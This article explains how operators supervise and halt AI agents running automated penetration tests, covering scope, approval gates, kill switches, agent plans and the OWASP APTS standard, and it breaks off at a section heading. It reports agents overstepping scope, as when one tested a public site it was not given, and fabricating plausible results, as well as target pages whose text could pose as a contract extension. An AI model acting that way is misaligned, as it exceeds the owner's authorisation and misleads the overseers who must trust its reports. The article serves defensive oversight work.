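# Seeing an AI Agent's Reasoning and Planned Actions in Order to Halt Automated Security Tests

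## Automated security tests and the operator's power to stop them

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system at the request of its owner. A tester, often from an outside firm, looks for weaknesses as a criminal would, then reports them so that the owner can fix them before a real attacker finds them. FedRAMP's *CSP Penetration Test Guidance*, a draft from the United States programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, lists what such tests may find: flaws in services and applications, insecure configurations, badly assigned privileges and risky behaviour by users. A test can also show whether the organisation notices an attack and how it responds.

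In an automated security test, or automated penetration test, software runs the attack. Scanning programs have handled parts of this work for decades by following a script, but a language model can choose the next step itself. As a result, the operator, who is responsible for a running test and has the authority to approve, pause or end it, types fewer commands and spends more time judging whether to let the software continue, based only on what the operator can see.

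### Permission and its limits

A hired tester may send a server exactly the same commands as an intruder, but the tester has permission. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it an offence to seek access to a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, and the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covers access "without authorization" or in excess of it. Testers therefore want the owner's specific, written consent before they start, because consent to test one server does not extend to another.

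The scope of a test is the set of systems, actions and hours the owner has authorised. The rules of engagement are the written terms of the test: the scope, the forbidden actions, the people to contact and the conditions for stopping.

In an invented example, the owner of a web shop at the network address 203.0.113.10 hires a firm to test it between 22:00 and 04:00. (Internet standards reserve this block of addresses for documentation.) The rules of engagement let the testers look for flaws and demonstrate them harmlessly. They forbid changing customer records or doing anything that would slow the shop down for buyers, and they include the telephone number of the engineer on call. A separate company handles card payments on its own server at 203.0.113.20. That server is out of scope because the shop's owner does not own it and cannot consent on the payment company's behalf, so the test must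 stop if it touches that server.

Only the contract puts the payment partner's server off limits. Nothing on the network marks this boundary. The shop contacts the partner at every purchase, and the partner's address appears in the shop's own pages.

Contracts have been slow to adapt to software that makes choices. Securify's *COAST*, a proposed scale for the autonomy of security tools, raises the question of what a common clause in rules of engagement, "automated tools are permitted", authorises. The clause would cover a scanner that lists open services, and it might also cover an agent that breaks into one machine and moves on to the next. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises buyers to ensure the service agreement and the insurance policies explicitly cover liability for an AI system's autonomous actions.

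### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, runs it through a tool and reads the result. The model on its own only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, enforces limits and keeps records.

In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model its instructions, including the rules of engagement, and a record of what has happened so far. The model usually then writes out its reasoning about the next step, known as chain of thought. It finishes with a tool call, which is the exact command or request for the harness to run, such as a request for the shop's search page. The harness runs the call, with or without checking it first, and adds the server's response to the record. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished, a time or cost limit is reached, or somebody stops it.

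Cobalt, a testing company, describes its product as a supervised agent that drives a real browser against a web application, reasons about what it finds, tries to confirm each weakness with evidence and writes up the findings. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an agent whose first approach keeps failing will back off and try another, whereas a simpler tool would repeat the same one. This adaptability makes agents useful, but it also means that the plan an operator read at 22:00 may not cover what the agent is doing at 02:00.

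In the loop, a tool call is only text until the harness runs it, and every method of stopping the tests depends on this. If the harness holds the call back, the action does not happen, regardless of what the model wrote or why.

### Four things an operator may see

Depending on what the harness displays, an operator may have four kinds of material to go on.

The action plan is available first. It lists the steps the agent says it will take, in order, with the target and purpose of each. Here the steps are to find the shop's public services, examine the login page, examine the search form and write the report. The agent may revise the plan after any result.

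The agent writes out its reasoning at each turn. For example, it might write that the checkout page refers to 203.0.113.20 and that this machine could hold order data worth examining. An operator who reads this in time has a warning before anything has gone wrong. But this is the model's own account, and experiments are needed to show how completely such accounts state what determined the action.

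The tool call is harder to misread than the agent's reasoning. If the call contains the address 203.0.113.20, a few lines of code can check whether that address is in scope and block the call if it isn't, without anyone having to interpret the agent's intentions.

The effects come last and include whatever the call does in the world, such as producing a server response, adding a line to a log, slowing a page or altering a record. These effects can reach systems the call wasn't sent to. If the agent places a trial order in the web shop, for example, the request goes to 203.0.113.10, which is in scope. The shop's server then sends a charge to the payment partner at 203.0.113.20, as it was designed to do. The test has now touched the payment partner, even though every command in the agent's log stayed within bounds. An operator who saw only the command log would have no reason to stop the test.

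The plan and the reasoning arrive early, but they are text the model writes about itself. The best evidence of what has actually happened comes later, from other machines. The tool call comes between the two and shows the exact action requested while the operator can still refuse it. This ordering causes much of the practical difficulty in halting a test.

### Replacing the tester's instinct

Human testers use their own judgment about when to stop. A tester who follows a link from the client's online shop to a page with another company's name on it will normally stop, because she knows who signed the contract and who will have to answer for the trespass. In *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing*, Jones (2026) reports that one participant made this point by saying "The AI guard rail is me" at a round table of security firms in Abu Dhabi in February 2026.

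When an agent runs the tests, that safeguard has to come from somewhere else. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), an unsigned essay on a personal blog, argues that people build a mental model of how a system fits together whereas language models match patterns, and that larger models will not close the gap. The essay offers no experiment to support this, and the claim looks doubtful given how quickly models have been improving. The case for explicit controls does not depend on it, because even an agent that understands networks very well may misread an ambiguous scope, and it works through the night, too fast for any supervisor to keep up by reading along.

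Two of the essay's other points hold up better. The first is that the same agent may behave differently on the same target from one day to the next. The essay makes this point about missed findings, but it applies equally to restraint. Leaving the payment partner alone in Monday's rehearsal doesn't show that the agent will do so on Tuesday. The second is that every page and error message from the target enters the record from which the model chooses its next step. A hostile or merely odd page may contain text that looks like an instruction or a grant of permission. A person would dismiss a web page that claimed to extend the contract, but a model may treat the claim as true, and if it goes into the agent's running notes on the target, it can affect many later steps.

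In an automated security test, explicit controls replace parts of a human tester's judgement. A list of permitted addresses, which the harness checks, replaces the tester's knowledge of the contract. An approval gate replaces hesitation before a risky step by making an action wait until a person or a fixed rule permits it. A pause serves when a tester would stop to telephone the client, and it preserves the state of the test so that it can resume. A kill switch replaces the tester's option of walking away. It is a control outside the model that ends the test and removes the model's ability to act. An owner can inspect and try out all of these controls before the test begins, which is not possible with a tester's instincts.

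### How common such tests are

Fully agent-run testing was still a minority practice in early 2026. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, a research summary from an international not-for-profit body that accredits security firms, reports that 9% of organisations use autonomous, agent-based testing, while 47% use AI to write reports and 44% use it to scan for and list vulnerabilities. The sample is small. Jones puts it at 62 providers in 19 countries, so 9% is about six firms. Simpson (2026) notes in CREST's announcement that the respondents were CREST-accredited, and accredited firms may well be more cautious than the rest of the market. The answers predate the announcement of 31 March 2026 and come from firms that sell tests, so they don't cover companies that run agents against their own systems.

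The growth of AI use in security testing is clearer than its current level. Of CREST's respondents, 69% used AI somewhere in their testing, and 76% had increased their use over the past year. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 536 practitioners for its 2026 report and found that 61% use AI in red-team work, the broader kind of exercise in which specialists play the attacker, up from a minority a year earlier. But "using AI" includes asking a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, so neither the 69% nor the 61% measures how autonomously the AI works.

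The 2026 accounts differ on what the tools can do. SecuritySenses' *A Discussion on OWASP Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS)* (2026) states in its introduction to an interview that current platforms can already map complex attack paths, decide what to exploit and act with minimal human intervention. Practitioners seem less impressed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports two surveys by Cobalt, in 2025 and 2026, of around 450 security professionals. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% to 9% between them (a different 9% from CREST's), and 78% of respondents said that fully automated scanning tools had missed critical vulnerabilities. Cobalt sells supervised testing and benefits from that answer. The question also concerned scanning tools in general, so the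 result is weak evidence about agents built on the newest models. For an operator, both accounts can be true, because a tool can miss serious flaws in the shop and still be capable of reaching the payment partner.

### A first standard, and who wrote it

In April 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance, issued version 0.1.0 of a standard for platforms that run automated security tests. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), or APTS, covers how a platform stays within bounds and under control while it looks for vulnerabilities, but not how to find them. Its 173 requirements fall into eight domains: scope enforcement (26 requirements), safety controls (20), human oversight (19), graduated autonomy (28), auditability (20), manipulation resistance (23), supply-chain trust (22) and reporting (15).

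The number of these requirements a platform must meet depends on its tier. Tier 1 has 72, and OWASP's *APTS* overview summarizes their purpose: the platform does not test outside its scope, an operator can stop it immediately, and it leaves an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85 requirements, mainly on transparency and verifiable findings. Tier 3 adds the last 16, for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous operation. Thirteen of the nineteen human-oversight requirements, including those for a pause and a kill switch, apply from Tier 1.

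The standard has limited authority. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* project page classes it as an incubator project, the category for early work. No body certifies platforms against it and no outside audit is required, so a vendor may assess itself and publish the result. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* reports that at publication every project lead, technical reviewer and named contributor worked for Astra Security, which sells an autonomous testing platform. The essay calls the standard a strong first draft from a biased source. OWASP's *Governance* document for the project partly addresses this concern, since it lets anyone contribute and says leadership belongs to the individual, regardless of employer. But existing leads appoint new ones by majority vote, so the founders can keep control for as long as they want. None of this weakens the case for requiring a kill switch.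 A vendor's influence is more likely to show in what the standard omits, and the essay finds no rule that a platform must disclose where the model processes the customer's data.

Because conformance is self-declared, the buyer has to do some checking. OWASP's *Evidence Request Checklist*, an appendix to the standard, suggests asking for five things first: a sample of the rules of engagement, a record of a kill-switch demonstration, an audit log tied to a finding, a customer report, and a statement of the platform's version, claimed tier and underlying model.

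A second standard, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), instead addresses whether an auditor can rely on the results of an autonomous test. It states that its evaluation does not certify safety or containment. Its lead authors also work for a vendor, Terra Security.

### What the operator does at each level of autonomy

APTS distinguishes four levels of autonomy, and the operator's role shrinks with each successive level. The table applies these levels to the web shop, based on the description in *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* and the titles of the standard's requirements.

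| Level | What the agent may do | What the operator does | In the web-shop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Assisted | Run one technique, then stop | Chooses the target, the technique and the settings every time | Orders a scan of 203.0.113.10, reads the result, orders the next step |
| L2 Supervised | Chain several techniques within one phase | Watches live and approves the move from exploring to exploiting | Lets the agent run its scans, then decides whether it may try out a suspected flaw in the search form |
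| L3 Semi-Autonomous | Carry out a whole attack chain inside fixed boundaries | Sets the boundaries beforehand and responds to alerts | Permits everything on 203.0.113.10 that the rules allow; gets an alert if the agent heads for 203.0.113.20 |
| L4 Autonomous | Run campaigns across many targets, find new ones and adapt its strategy | Reviews summaries periodically, weekly in the essay's account | Learns afterwards which of the owner's other machines the agent found and tested |

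The important step is from L2 to L3. A guide from the SANS Institute describes a similar set of levels for AI in security work generally, and places the biggest increase in authority at the point where the system can first act without a person approving each action. In APTS, the agent already has some of that authority at L2, where it chains scans without asking each time, but a person must still approve the use of any flaw it finds. At L3 the agent no longer needs that approval, so the operator can only interrupt it, which works only if the operator notices in time.

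The same level number means different things on different scales. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) grades security tools by analogy with self-driving cars, and its Level 2 means the AI suggests attacks and a human executes all of them. In a scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance, Level 2 means a person approves a whole plan and the agent then executes it as a batch. APTS's L2 differs from both. A vendor's claim to offer "Level 2" therefore tells a customer very little until the vendor says which actions a person must approve or carry out.

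L4 raises its own problem with scope. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* points out that APTS requires a scope that the agent cannot alter, but also provides for agents that discover and add new targets, without explaining how the two fit together. Both can hold if the owner fixes an outer boundary, say every machine registered to the shop's company and never the payment partner, and the agent may add targets only inside it. It is still hard to tell who owns a machine that the agent has just found when nobody is available to ask. The standard is also least strict at this level. Of the eight Tier 3 requirements in the graduated-autonomy domain, seven use SHOULD, which marks a recommendation in standards language, and only the one on verifying containment uses MUST.

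The essay also objects that the ladder assumes a single decision-maker. In newer platforms, one agent explores, a second selects targets and a third attacks, possibly at different levels of autonomy. The attacking agent may then go out of scope because the exploring agent wrongly described the payment server as part of the shop. This step would look reasonable to an operator who watches only the attacking agent.

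At L3 and above, the operator can review a test without time pressure only before it starts, when the boundaries and the agent's plan are available.

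## What an agent's action plan contains

An agent may have no separate plan for an operator to read before a test. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of testing agents built on language models, describes some whose only plan is the growing record of what they have read and written so far. Others keep a tree of tasks, or a graph showing which tasks depend on others. Developers chose these forms to get agents through long tests, but the choice also determines what an operator can check.

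### Free text

In the simplest design, the plan is whatever the model writes before each tool call. For the web shop, the model's first paragraph might name all four steps, from finding the public services to writing the report. After the first result, the model writes a new paragraph, which may repeat the old steps, change them or leave some out. Some agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, also keep a to-do list, which is also text the model rewrites.

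The operator can read all of this and compare any address in it with the scope. This comparison is harder to automate because the model doesn't have to name a target in a fixed place, or at all. For example, "Look into the order system next" could refer to the shop's server or the payment partner's.

A plan written in free text also doesn't show how much work each step involves. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) watched Claude Code look for open ports, the numbered entry points where a server's services accept connections. It tried every port in one session, the 1,000 most common in another, and a list of its own in a third. "Find the public services" would describe all three, though a full scan covers 65,535 ports and sends the shop far more traffic.

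The operator also can't tell what information the model lacked when it wrote the plan. Harnesses shorten long records to fit the model's limits. One system in the survey by Peng and colleagues keeps only the first and last 3,000 characters of any command output longer than 30,000. A notice in the middle that another company owns the machine would never reach the model.

### PentestGPT's task tree

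*PentestGPT* (2023) introduced a more orderly form, and many later systems copied it. Its developers had first tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on practice machines and found that the commonest cause of failure was the loss of earlier results. The models also tended to chase whatever they had found last. The remedy was a task tree, an outline with the target at its root, in which every task sits under exactly one parent and carries attributes such as its status. Partway through the web-shop test it might read:

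- 1\. Find the public services (completed): one web service
- 2\. Test the web service (ongoing)
  - 2.1 Examine the login page (completed)
  - 2.2 Examine the search form (to do)

Three separate model sessions share the work. A reasoning session maintains the tree, lists the tasks that are ready and picks the most promising one. A generation session starts fresh for each task and expands it into detailed steps, then into exact commands. A parsing session condenses tool output, web pages and source code before they go to the reasoning session. In the 2023 version, a person ran the commands.

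After every update, the system checks that only the leaves of the task tree, its lowest-level tasks, have changed, because one action should not rewrite the levels above it. If anything else has changed, the model must redo the update. An operator can see which tasks are finished and which are pending, query a copy of the tree without changing the original, and correct the tree by hand.

The check covers only the tree's structure, so it would pass a leaf wrongly marked "completed" or a new leaf for the payment partner's server. The tree also doesn't include the commands. The generation session writes them from a short task description. Leaving out the wider context keeps that session focused, but if the rule against slowing the shop down appears only in the reasoning session, the generation session writes commands without that rule.

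One way to constrain the tree is to write its tasks in advance. In *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025), the model chooses from a predefined list, which an owner can read in full before the test. However, the list omits any task that nobody foresaw, and the model still writes the commands.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, instead moved the tree out of the model's text and into ordinary software. Their version labels each entry as an observation, a hypothesis or an action. An operator could therefore see that "203.0.113.20 belongs to the shop" is a guess. The software also gives each branch a difficulty score:

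difficulty = 0.3 × remaining steps + 0.3 × (1 − evidence) + 0.2 × memory used + 0.2 × (1 − past success)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and "memory used" is the share of the model's text limit already used. If the difficulty score is above 0.6, the agent goes back to exploring. If it is below 0.3, the agent tries to exploit what it has found. In between, the model decides. Suppose a suspected flaw in the search form scores 0.5 for remaining steps, 0.5 for evidence, 0.2 for memory and 0.5 for past success. The difficulty is 0.44, so the model decides. If evidence then rises to 0.8 and the remaining steps fall to 0.2, the difficulty drops to 0.26 and the agent moves to exploitation. At APTS's L2, where a person must approve that move, the score would give useful advance warning. But it has no term for permission or harm, so an easy route through the payment partner would get a low difficulty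 score.

The current autonomous PentestGPT stores tasks in a database. According to *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026), each task has a target, an objective, a completion condition, a status and dependencies, and fixed code validates it before a second model role carries it out. The planning model may propose only one new task at a time and must select that task immediately. An operator therefore gets a precise record of past tasks and the next step, but can see little of what the agent will do after that.

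### A planner with preconditions and effects

Classical planning is a branch of artificial intelligence older than language models. A classical planner is ordinary software that stores a list of facts and a library of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can run, and effects, which are facts that are true afterwards. For example, the action "Examine the search form" might require that a search form exists at 203.0.113.10. The planner uses logic to work out which sequences of actions are possible.

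The traditional method needs a complete description of the target at the start, which an outside tester doesn't have. Wang and colleagues got round this in a system called CheckMate by leaving some effects blank until the action has run. Each round goes as follows:

1. The planner finds every action in its library that it could eventually reach from the current facts, and lists the first step towards each.
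2. A language model picks one step from that list.
3. An agent runs it, following a prompt for that action in which the planner has filled in details such as the address.
4. The planner adds the action's effects to its facts. Where the effects were blank, fixed rules or a language model first translate the output into facts.

The rounds continue until the system reaches its goal or runs out of actions.

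This gives an operator much more to check. The operator can inspect the whole library before the test and, during it, see the current facts, the possible next steps and the preconditions that put each step on the list. Wang and colleagues mention preconditions such as known applications, web addresses and passwords, but not permission. They describe the set as extensible, so an owner could require "this address is in scope" for every action. No action against the payment partner's server would then appear on the list, as long as the facts were right.

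The plan's weak point is the accuracy of its facts. If the translating model wrongly records 203.0.113.20 as one of the shop's machines, the planner will derive logically valid steps from that error. The published algorithm also adds facts but has no step for removing those that are no longer true. It is as hard to see why the language model picks one step over another as it is in any other system. An action's stated effects describe what the tester expects to gain, so side effects, such as a slower shop, appear only if somebody wrote them into the action.

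Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 practice targets, each a small isolated system with a known flaw. It obtained a working command line with an ordinary user's rights in 88% of its attempts. Its success rates were more than 20% above those of Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, the best of the existing systems they tried. On 20 tasks that both could solve, CheckMate cost $0.68 on average, 53% less than Claude Code, and took 7.75 minutes, 54% less.

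The figures on stability matter more to an operator. The researchers ran each task three times. CheckMate succeeded in all three runs on every task, while Claude Code did so on 75% of tasks. The standard deviation of CheckMate's running time was 9.3% of the mean, compared with 32.5% for Claude Code. An unusual run is easier to spot when a system takes about the same time on each run. Giving Claude Code a structured plan file to update after every command also improved its efficiency, but by less than the planner did.

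These results come from the system's own developers, who used a model that newer ones have since surpassed. The experiment measured success at breaking in, and its practice targets had no neighboring off-limits systems, such as a payment partner's, so it could not show whether better planning keeps an agent within its authorized scope.

### Why a plan goes stale

A tester plans with partial knowledge and uses the early steps to learn more. In one of CheckMate's runs, the first scan found a message-handling program on an unusual port, so the second step was to find out the program's version. The third and last step depended on that version, so nobody could have written it into the plan at the start.

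The web-shop plan has the same weakness. The step "Examine the search form" works only if the shop has one. If the first step reveals a forgotten administration page, a competent tester will want to look at that page before continuing with the plan. A tester who gains access to a new account also has to go back and look around again with the new rights. Peng and colleagues count this as a limitation of plans that run through fixed phases in order.

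An agent may have to revise its original plan to test well, so the operator needs to know whether each revision stays within the terms that the owner accepted.

### Bad plans, bad execution and abandoned plans

When an agent does something it shouldn't, the plan may have been wrong, or the agent may have carried it out badly or abandoned it. An operator would look for each problem in a different place.

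An agent's plan can look sensible even when it has the wrong target. In an account for BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, Andrew Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, described an example from his home laboratory. He had installed a private copy of Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop that OWASP publishes for training, and asked an agent to understand the target application's attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker could try to get in. The agent could look up addresses, send web requests, scan ports and search for content. It did the task competently, but on the public copy of Juice Shop on the internet instead of his private one.

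Buchanan called such conduct "technically coherent" from the agent's perspective but "operationally wrong" from his. Both copies fitted the description, and the agent had no information about which one he meant. An operator reading "target: Juice Shop" would probably have approved it. An address instead of a name would have exposed the mistake, and Buchanan's remedy was to restrict the agent to his lab's address range. This is one man's account of one home experiment, with no model named and no count of runs, but the mechanism is credible even without statistics.

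A plan can also be poor as a whole even when each task in it is reasonable. Lovelace and colleagues ran the autonomous PentestGPT three times, using Claude Opus 5, against a longer practice target. Each run produced between 56 and 59 tasks, nearly all to explore or test the same two services, and no run gained a foothold. The agent never repeated an objective. It kept dividing the work into smaller pieces, and an operator checking one task at a time would have found little to object to.

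In bad execution, the plan is right but the command is wrong. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs of five older systems and attributed 42% to bad execution, where the agent chose a suitable approach but lacked a tool, mistyped a command or misread the output. The other 58% were failures of planning or memory, such as committing too early to one route or forgetting a password found earlier. All 200 were failures to break in, so the percentages don't apply to scope violations. A mistyped address can still turn a permitted step into a scope violation, and the error will appear only in the tool call because the plan is unchanged.

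Buchanan's agent also corrupted the plan's record of progress by making up plausible results when it couldn't complete some steps cleanly. He then required it to return the raw tool output with every conclusion. The autonomous PentestGPT has a stricter rule, under which fixed code accepts an observation only if it is an exact extract from real output. Either measure lets an operator trust a step marked "completed" a little more.

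An agent may also abandon a plan without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues followed Claude Code through a test that it completed in 26 steps and CheckMate completed in three. Claude Code's first scan failed because it lacked administrator rights, and it wrote its own scanning programs instead of requesting those rights. Later it spent a long time setting up one tool, then switched to an unrelated script. It had reasons to change course, but an operator relying on a plan from the start of the test would have been misinformed about what it was doing. To detect such changes, a person or program has to compare the plan with the agent's tool calls as they happen, which is part of monitoring a running test.

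### A plan for the web shop

The four steps described so far are not detailed enough for an operator to check. The table adds that detail, using only what the rules of engagement allow. The whole plan ends at 04:00, even if the agent has not finished.

| Step | Target | Purpose | Expected effect | Reversibility | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the public services | 203.0.113.10 only | Learn what outsiders can reach | Extra traffic and log entries | Traffic ends with the step; log entries remain | The shop slows beyond the agreed limit, or the step needs another address |
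| 2. Examine the login page | Login page on 203.0.113.10, with a test account from the owner | Check that it handles failed logins safely | A few failed logins; the test account may lock | The owner can unlock the account | The account locks, or a real customer's account is affected |
| 3. Examine the search form | Search form on 203.0.113.10 | Check that it handles unexpected input safely | Odd searches in the log, perhaps error pages; no changed records | Nothing to undo if the form only reads data | A record changes, customer data appears, or traffic goes to 203.0.113.20 |
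| 4. Write the report | The testing firm's own storage | Give the owner findings with evidence | A new file; no traffic to the shop | The firm can correct or delete the draft | A finding lacks tool output, or the draft contains customer data |

Omitting a step's expected effect is more dangerous than omitting its target. Without a target, nobody can tell whether the step is in scope, but people easily notice that the target is missing. A plan without the expected effect still looks complete. Suppose the agent replaces step 3 with "examine the checkout". It gives the target as 203.0.113.10 and the purpose as seeing whether the checkout handles odd orders safely, and it will stop if a customer record changes. This step appears to comply with the rules. If the agent also gave the expected effect, "creates an order, for which the shop sends a charge to 203.0.113.20", the operator would refuse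 the step.

Leaving out a step's effect also weakens two other fields, because nobody can judge whether the step is reversible without knowing what it does, or choose a sensible stopping condition without knowing what might go wrong. The purpose is less critical because an operator can enforce every limit in the table without it. Whether the stated purpose is the real one is a separate problem.

Published systems tend to omit this field. Somma, Großpointner and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, tested simulated factory robots with an agent whose tasks have a number, a description, a target, dependencies and a type. The software checks that each task follows the required format before passing it on. One example task, to exploit a weakness in a robot's communication software, passes this check even though it includes nothing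 about what the robot might do as a result. Tasks in the autonomous PentestGPT have a completion condition, but that marks when the agent has succeeded, and a test may need to stop well before then.

Prohibitions also belong in a separate field, so that code does not mistake them for requests. Lovelace and colleagues found that a fixed check in PentestGPT rejected tasks containing phrases such as "do not read the flag" (the flag is a file that proves a successful break-in), because the code treated any mention of the action as a request to perform it.

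The agent can't always fill in the expected effect column itself, because the checkout page may not show that a trial order triggers a real charge. The shop's engineers know this, so they should complete or correct the column before the test begins.

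## Checking and approving actions before they run

The agent carries out its plan one tool call at a time, and an approval gate can allow each call, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides. Fixed code can decide most calls without a person, but it must base each decision on the call itself and the owner's terms, because the agent's description of either may be wrong.

### Finding the real target

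The harness first parses the call, splitting its text into the program to run, its settings and its target. A request for one web page is easy to parse. A command line is harder because it can chain several programs or start a script whose contents don't appear in the command. The command "run check.py" contains no address, though the script may contact dozens of machines. Agents write such scripts, as Claude Code did in the comparison with CheckMate. If the harness can't determine which machines a script will contact, it may refuse to run the script, show the whole script to a person, or confine it so that every connection it tries to open goes through the same check as an ordinary call.

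The harness then works out where the call will go. People and agents mostly use names, but computers connect to numerical addresses, which they look up in the Domain Name System (DNS). Suppose the web shop's owner has pointed the name pay.shop.example at the payment partner's server, 203.0.113.20. A gate that permitted every name ending in shop.example would let the agent through to the partner's server, so the gate has to check the address that the connection will use. It also has to repeat the check for each connection, since a name may lead somewhere else an hour later and a permitted page may redirect the agent to another company's site. OWASP covers redirects and DNS in separate requirements of APTS, both in Tier 1.

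### The admission rule

Once the harness knows the target, it can compare the call with the authorisation. APTS requires this check before the action runs (SE-006, "Pre-Action Scope Validation"). A later check could detect a scan of the payment partner's server, but the unauthorised access would already have happened.

An exact version of the check comes from dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, a framework for judging whether a testing tool is fit for paid, authorised work. He objects to tools whose scope exists only as text in the model's instructions, because an agent that strays may cross a legal line and the operator may learn of it only from the final report. In his scheme, the owner's permission reaches the harness as a grant, a small signed file that identifies the client, the operator and the test. It also sets out the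 permitted targets, the hours and a ceiling on how risky an action may be. The harness may run an action on a target only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. The signature on the grant is valid.
2. The current time falls between the grant's start and end times.
3. The grant's one-time number, called a nonce, is unused.
4. The grant names this copy of the harness as its recipient.
5. The target and the action, taken together, fall within the grant.
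6. The target and the action, taken together, fall within the harness's local settings.

The first condition stops anyone from adding the payment partner to the grant after the owner has signed it. The second restricts actions to the hours of 22:00 to 04:00. The third and fourth prevent anyone from reusing last month's grant or running it on a different machine. The fifth checks the target and action together because permission to read a page on the shop's server doesn't include permission to delete one.

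The testing firm's local settings can only narrow the owner's grant. If the owner permits testing on all of 203.0.113.10 but the firm's settings exclude the checkout, the agent may not touch the checkout. The model's output during the test cannot widen the grant or the settings, so the gate applies the same limits even if the model reads on a web page that the contract has been extended and treats this as true.

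If a harness applied the third condition literally to every action, each grant would cover only one action, because the first would use up the nonce. A working harness would presumably claim the grant once, at the start of the run, and tie later actions to that claim. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the client made the grant. Both sides currently share the secret used for signing, so the testing firm could have made the grant without the client. Dos Santos recommends replacing the shared secret with a key pair, so that only the client can sign and the harness can only verify.

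### What happened when its developer tested NeuroSploit

The paper tests part of this rule on NeuroSploit, an open-source testing harness. The paper's author also built NeuroSploit, which he discloses as a competing interest. He used the code as it stood on 18 September 2026 and ran six cases that needed no language model.

NeuroSploit behaved as intended in five cases. It accepted a valid grant, refused one with altered contents, refused one with the wrong signing key, and flagged one past its end time as expired. When the local scope contained a machine outside the grant, it removed that machine from the scope.

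In the sixth case, the run's main target was outside the grant. NeuroSploit should have refused to start, but it scanned the target and recorded the start of the test as "allow".

In the web-shop test, the same fault would let a typing error cause an unauthorized scan. If an operator with a grant for only 203.0.113.10 entered 203.0.113.20 as the main target, the harness would correctly confine its agents to the shop but still scan the payment partner. The log would make this worse, because anyone reviewing it later would see that the harness had allowed the action. Tamper-evident logs wouldn't help, since nobody would have altered the entry.

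The fault was a missing check at one point of entry. The individual parts worked, and all 312 of the project's automated software tests passed, including 27 on grants and scope. A buyer should therefore try a forbidden target everywhere a target can enter the system, including the opening command, instead of accepting a demonstration that the signature check works.

A developer's report of a fault in his own tool is fairly credible, but his comparison with other systems is weaker evidence. He gives NeuroSploit partial credit for enforced authorisation and PentestGPT and three other systems none. He did the scoring alone, mostly from papers and public code, and he notes that a missing claim doesn't prove a missing feature. The six cases also cover only part of his own list. He has yet to report results for redirects, names whose address changes during a run, and unusual ways of writing an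 address.

### Sorting permitted actions by impact

A call can meet all six conditions and still do harm. The trial order described earlier goes to 203.0.113.10 during the permitted hours and under a valid grant. The grant's limit on risky actions would stop the order only if the harness identified this form, unlike the search form, as one that makes a purchase.

For this reason the gate also classifies each permitted call by its likely impact. APTS requires "Impact Classification and CIA Scoring" from Tier 1. CIA stands for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the shop's case, exposing a customer's address would breach confidentiality, changing an order would damage integrity, and slowing the site would reduce availability. A Tier 2 requirement gives three impact tiers in rising order: automated, approval and prohibited. These are separate from the standard's three compliance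 tiers. The table shows how the impact tiers and the scope check apply to calls the web-shop agent might propose.

| Proposed call | Where it goes | Possible harm | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the search page | 203.0.113.10 | An extra log entry | Run it |
| Try several wrong passwords on the owner's test account | 203.0.113.10 | The account may lock | Ask the operator |
| Fetch a page from pay.shop.example | 203.0.113.20 | Trespass on the partner's server | Refuse |
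| Submit a trial order | 203.0.113.10, which then sends a charge to 203.0.113.20 | A false order and a charge at the partner | Refuse |
| Run a script that the harness can't analyse | Unknown | Unknown | Refuse, or ask with the full script attached |

Code can make the right decision on the trial order only if the shop's engineers have recorded the charge in the plan's expected-effect column.

The gate can check actions against a list of what the agent may do (an allowlist) or a list of what it may not (a blocklist). The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a blocklist that nobody can bypass for destructive commands, such as those that erase files or database tables. APTS requires an allowlist in SC-020, "Action Allowlist Enforcement External to the Model". An allowlist is safer for a test with narrow terms because it stops harmful actions its author didn't anticipate, which a blocklist would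 let through, but it will also hold up useful actions. The two are easy to combine, with the blocklist covering actions that no operator may approve.

SC-020's title specifies that the list is "External to the Model", which matters as much as the list itself. T Y and Nath (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that developers designed most existing safeguards for chatbots, assuming that a person supervises, the inputs are trustworthy and the output is only text. A testing agent reads material from a system that may be hostile, and the agent's output becomes commands. A list in the harness works regardless of the model's conclusions, whereas a list in the model's instructions would be only part of the text that influences those conclusions.

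Some tools replace the tiers with a score. NeuroSploit scores actions on industrial equipment by adding five numbers, one each for the action, the asset, the communication protocol, the privileges in use and how far the damage could spread. It forbids commands that would disrupt a machine and permits those that only read from it. A sum is easy to calculate, but it can give a drastic action on an unimportant machine the same score as a mild one on a critical machine, so an operator who has to approve the action needs to see the five numbers as well as the total.

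### What the approver needs to see

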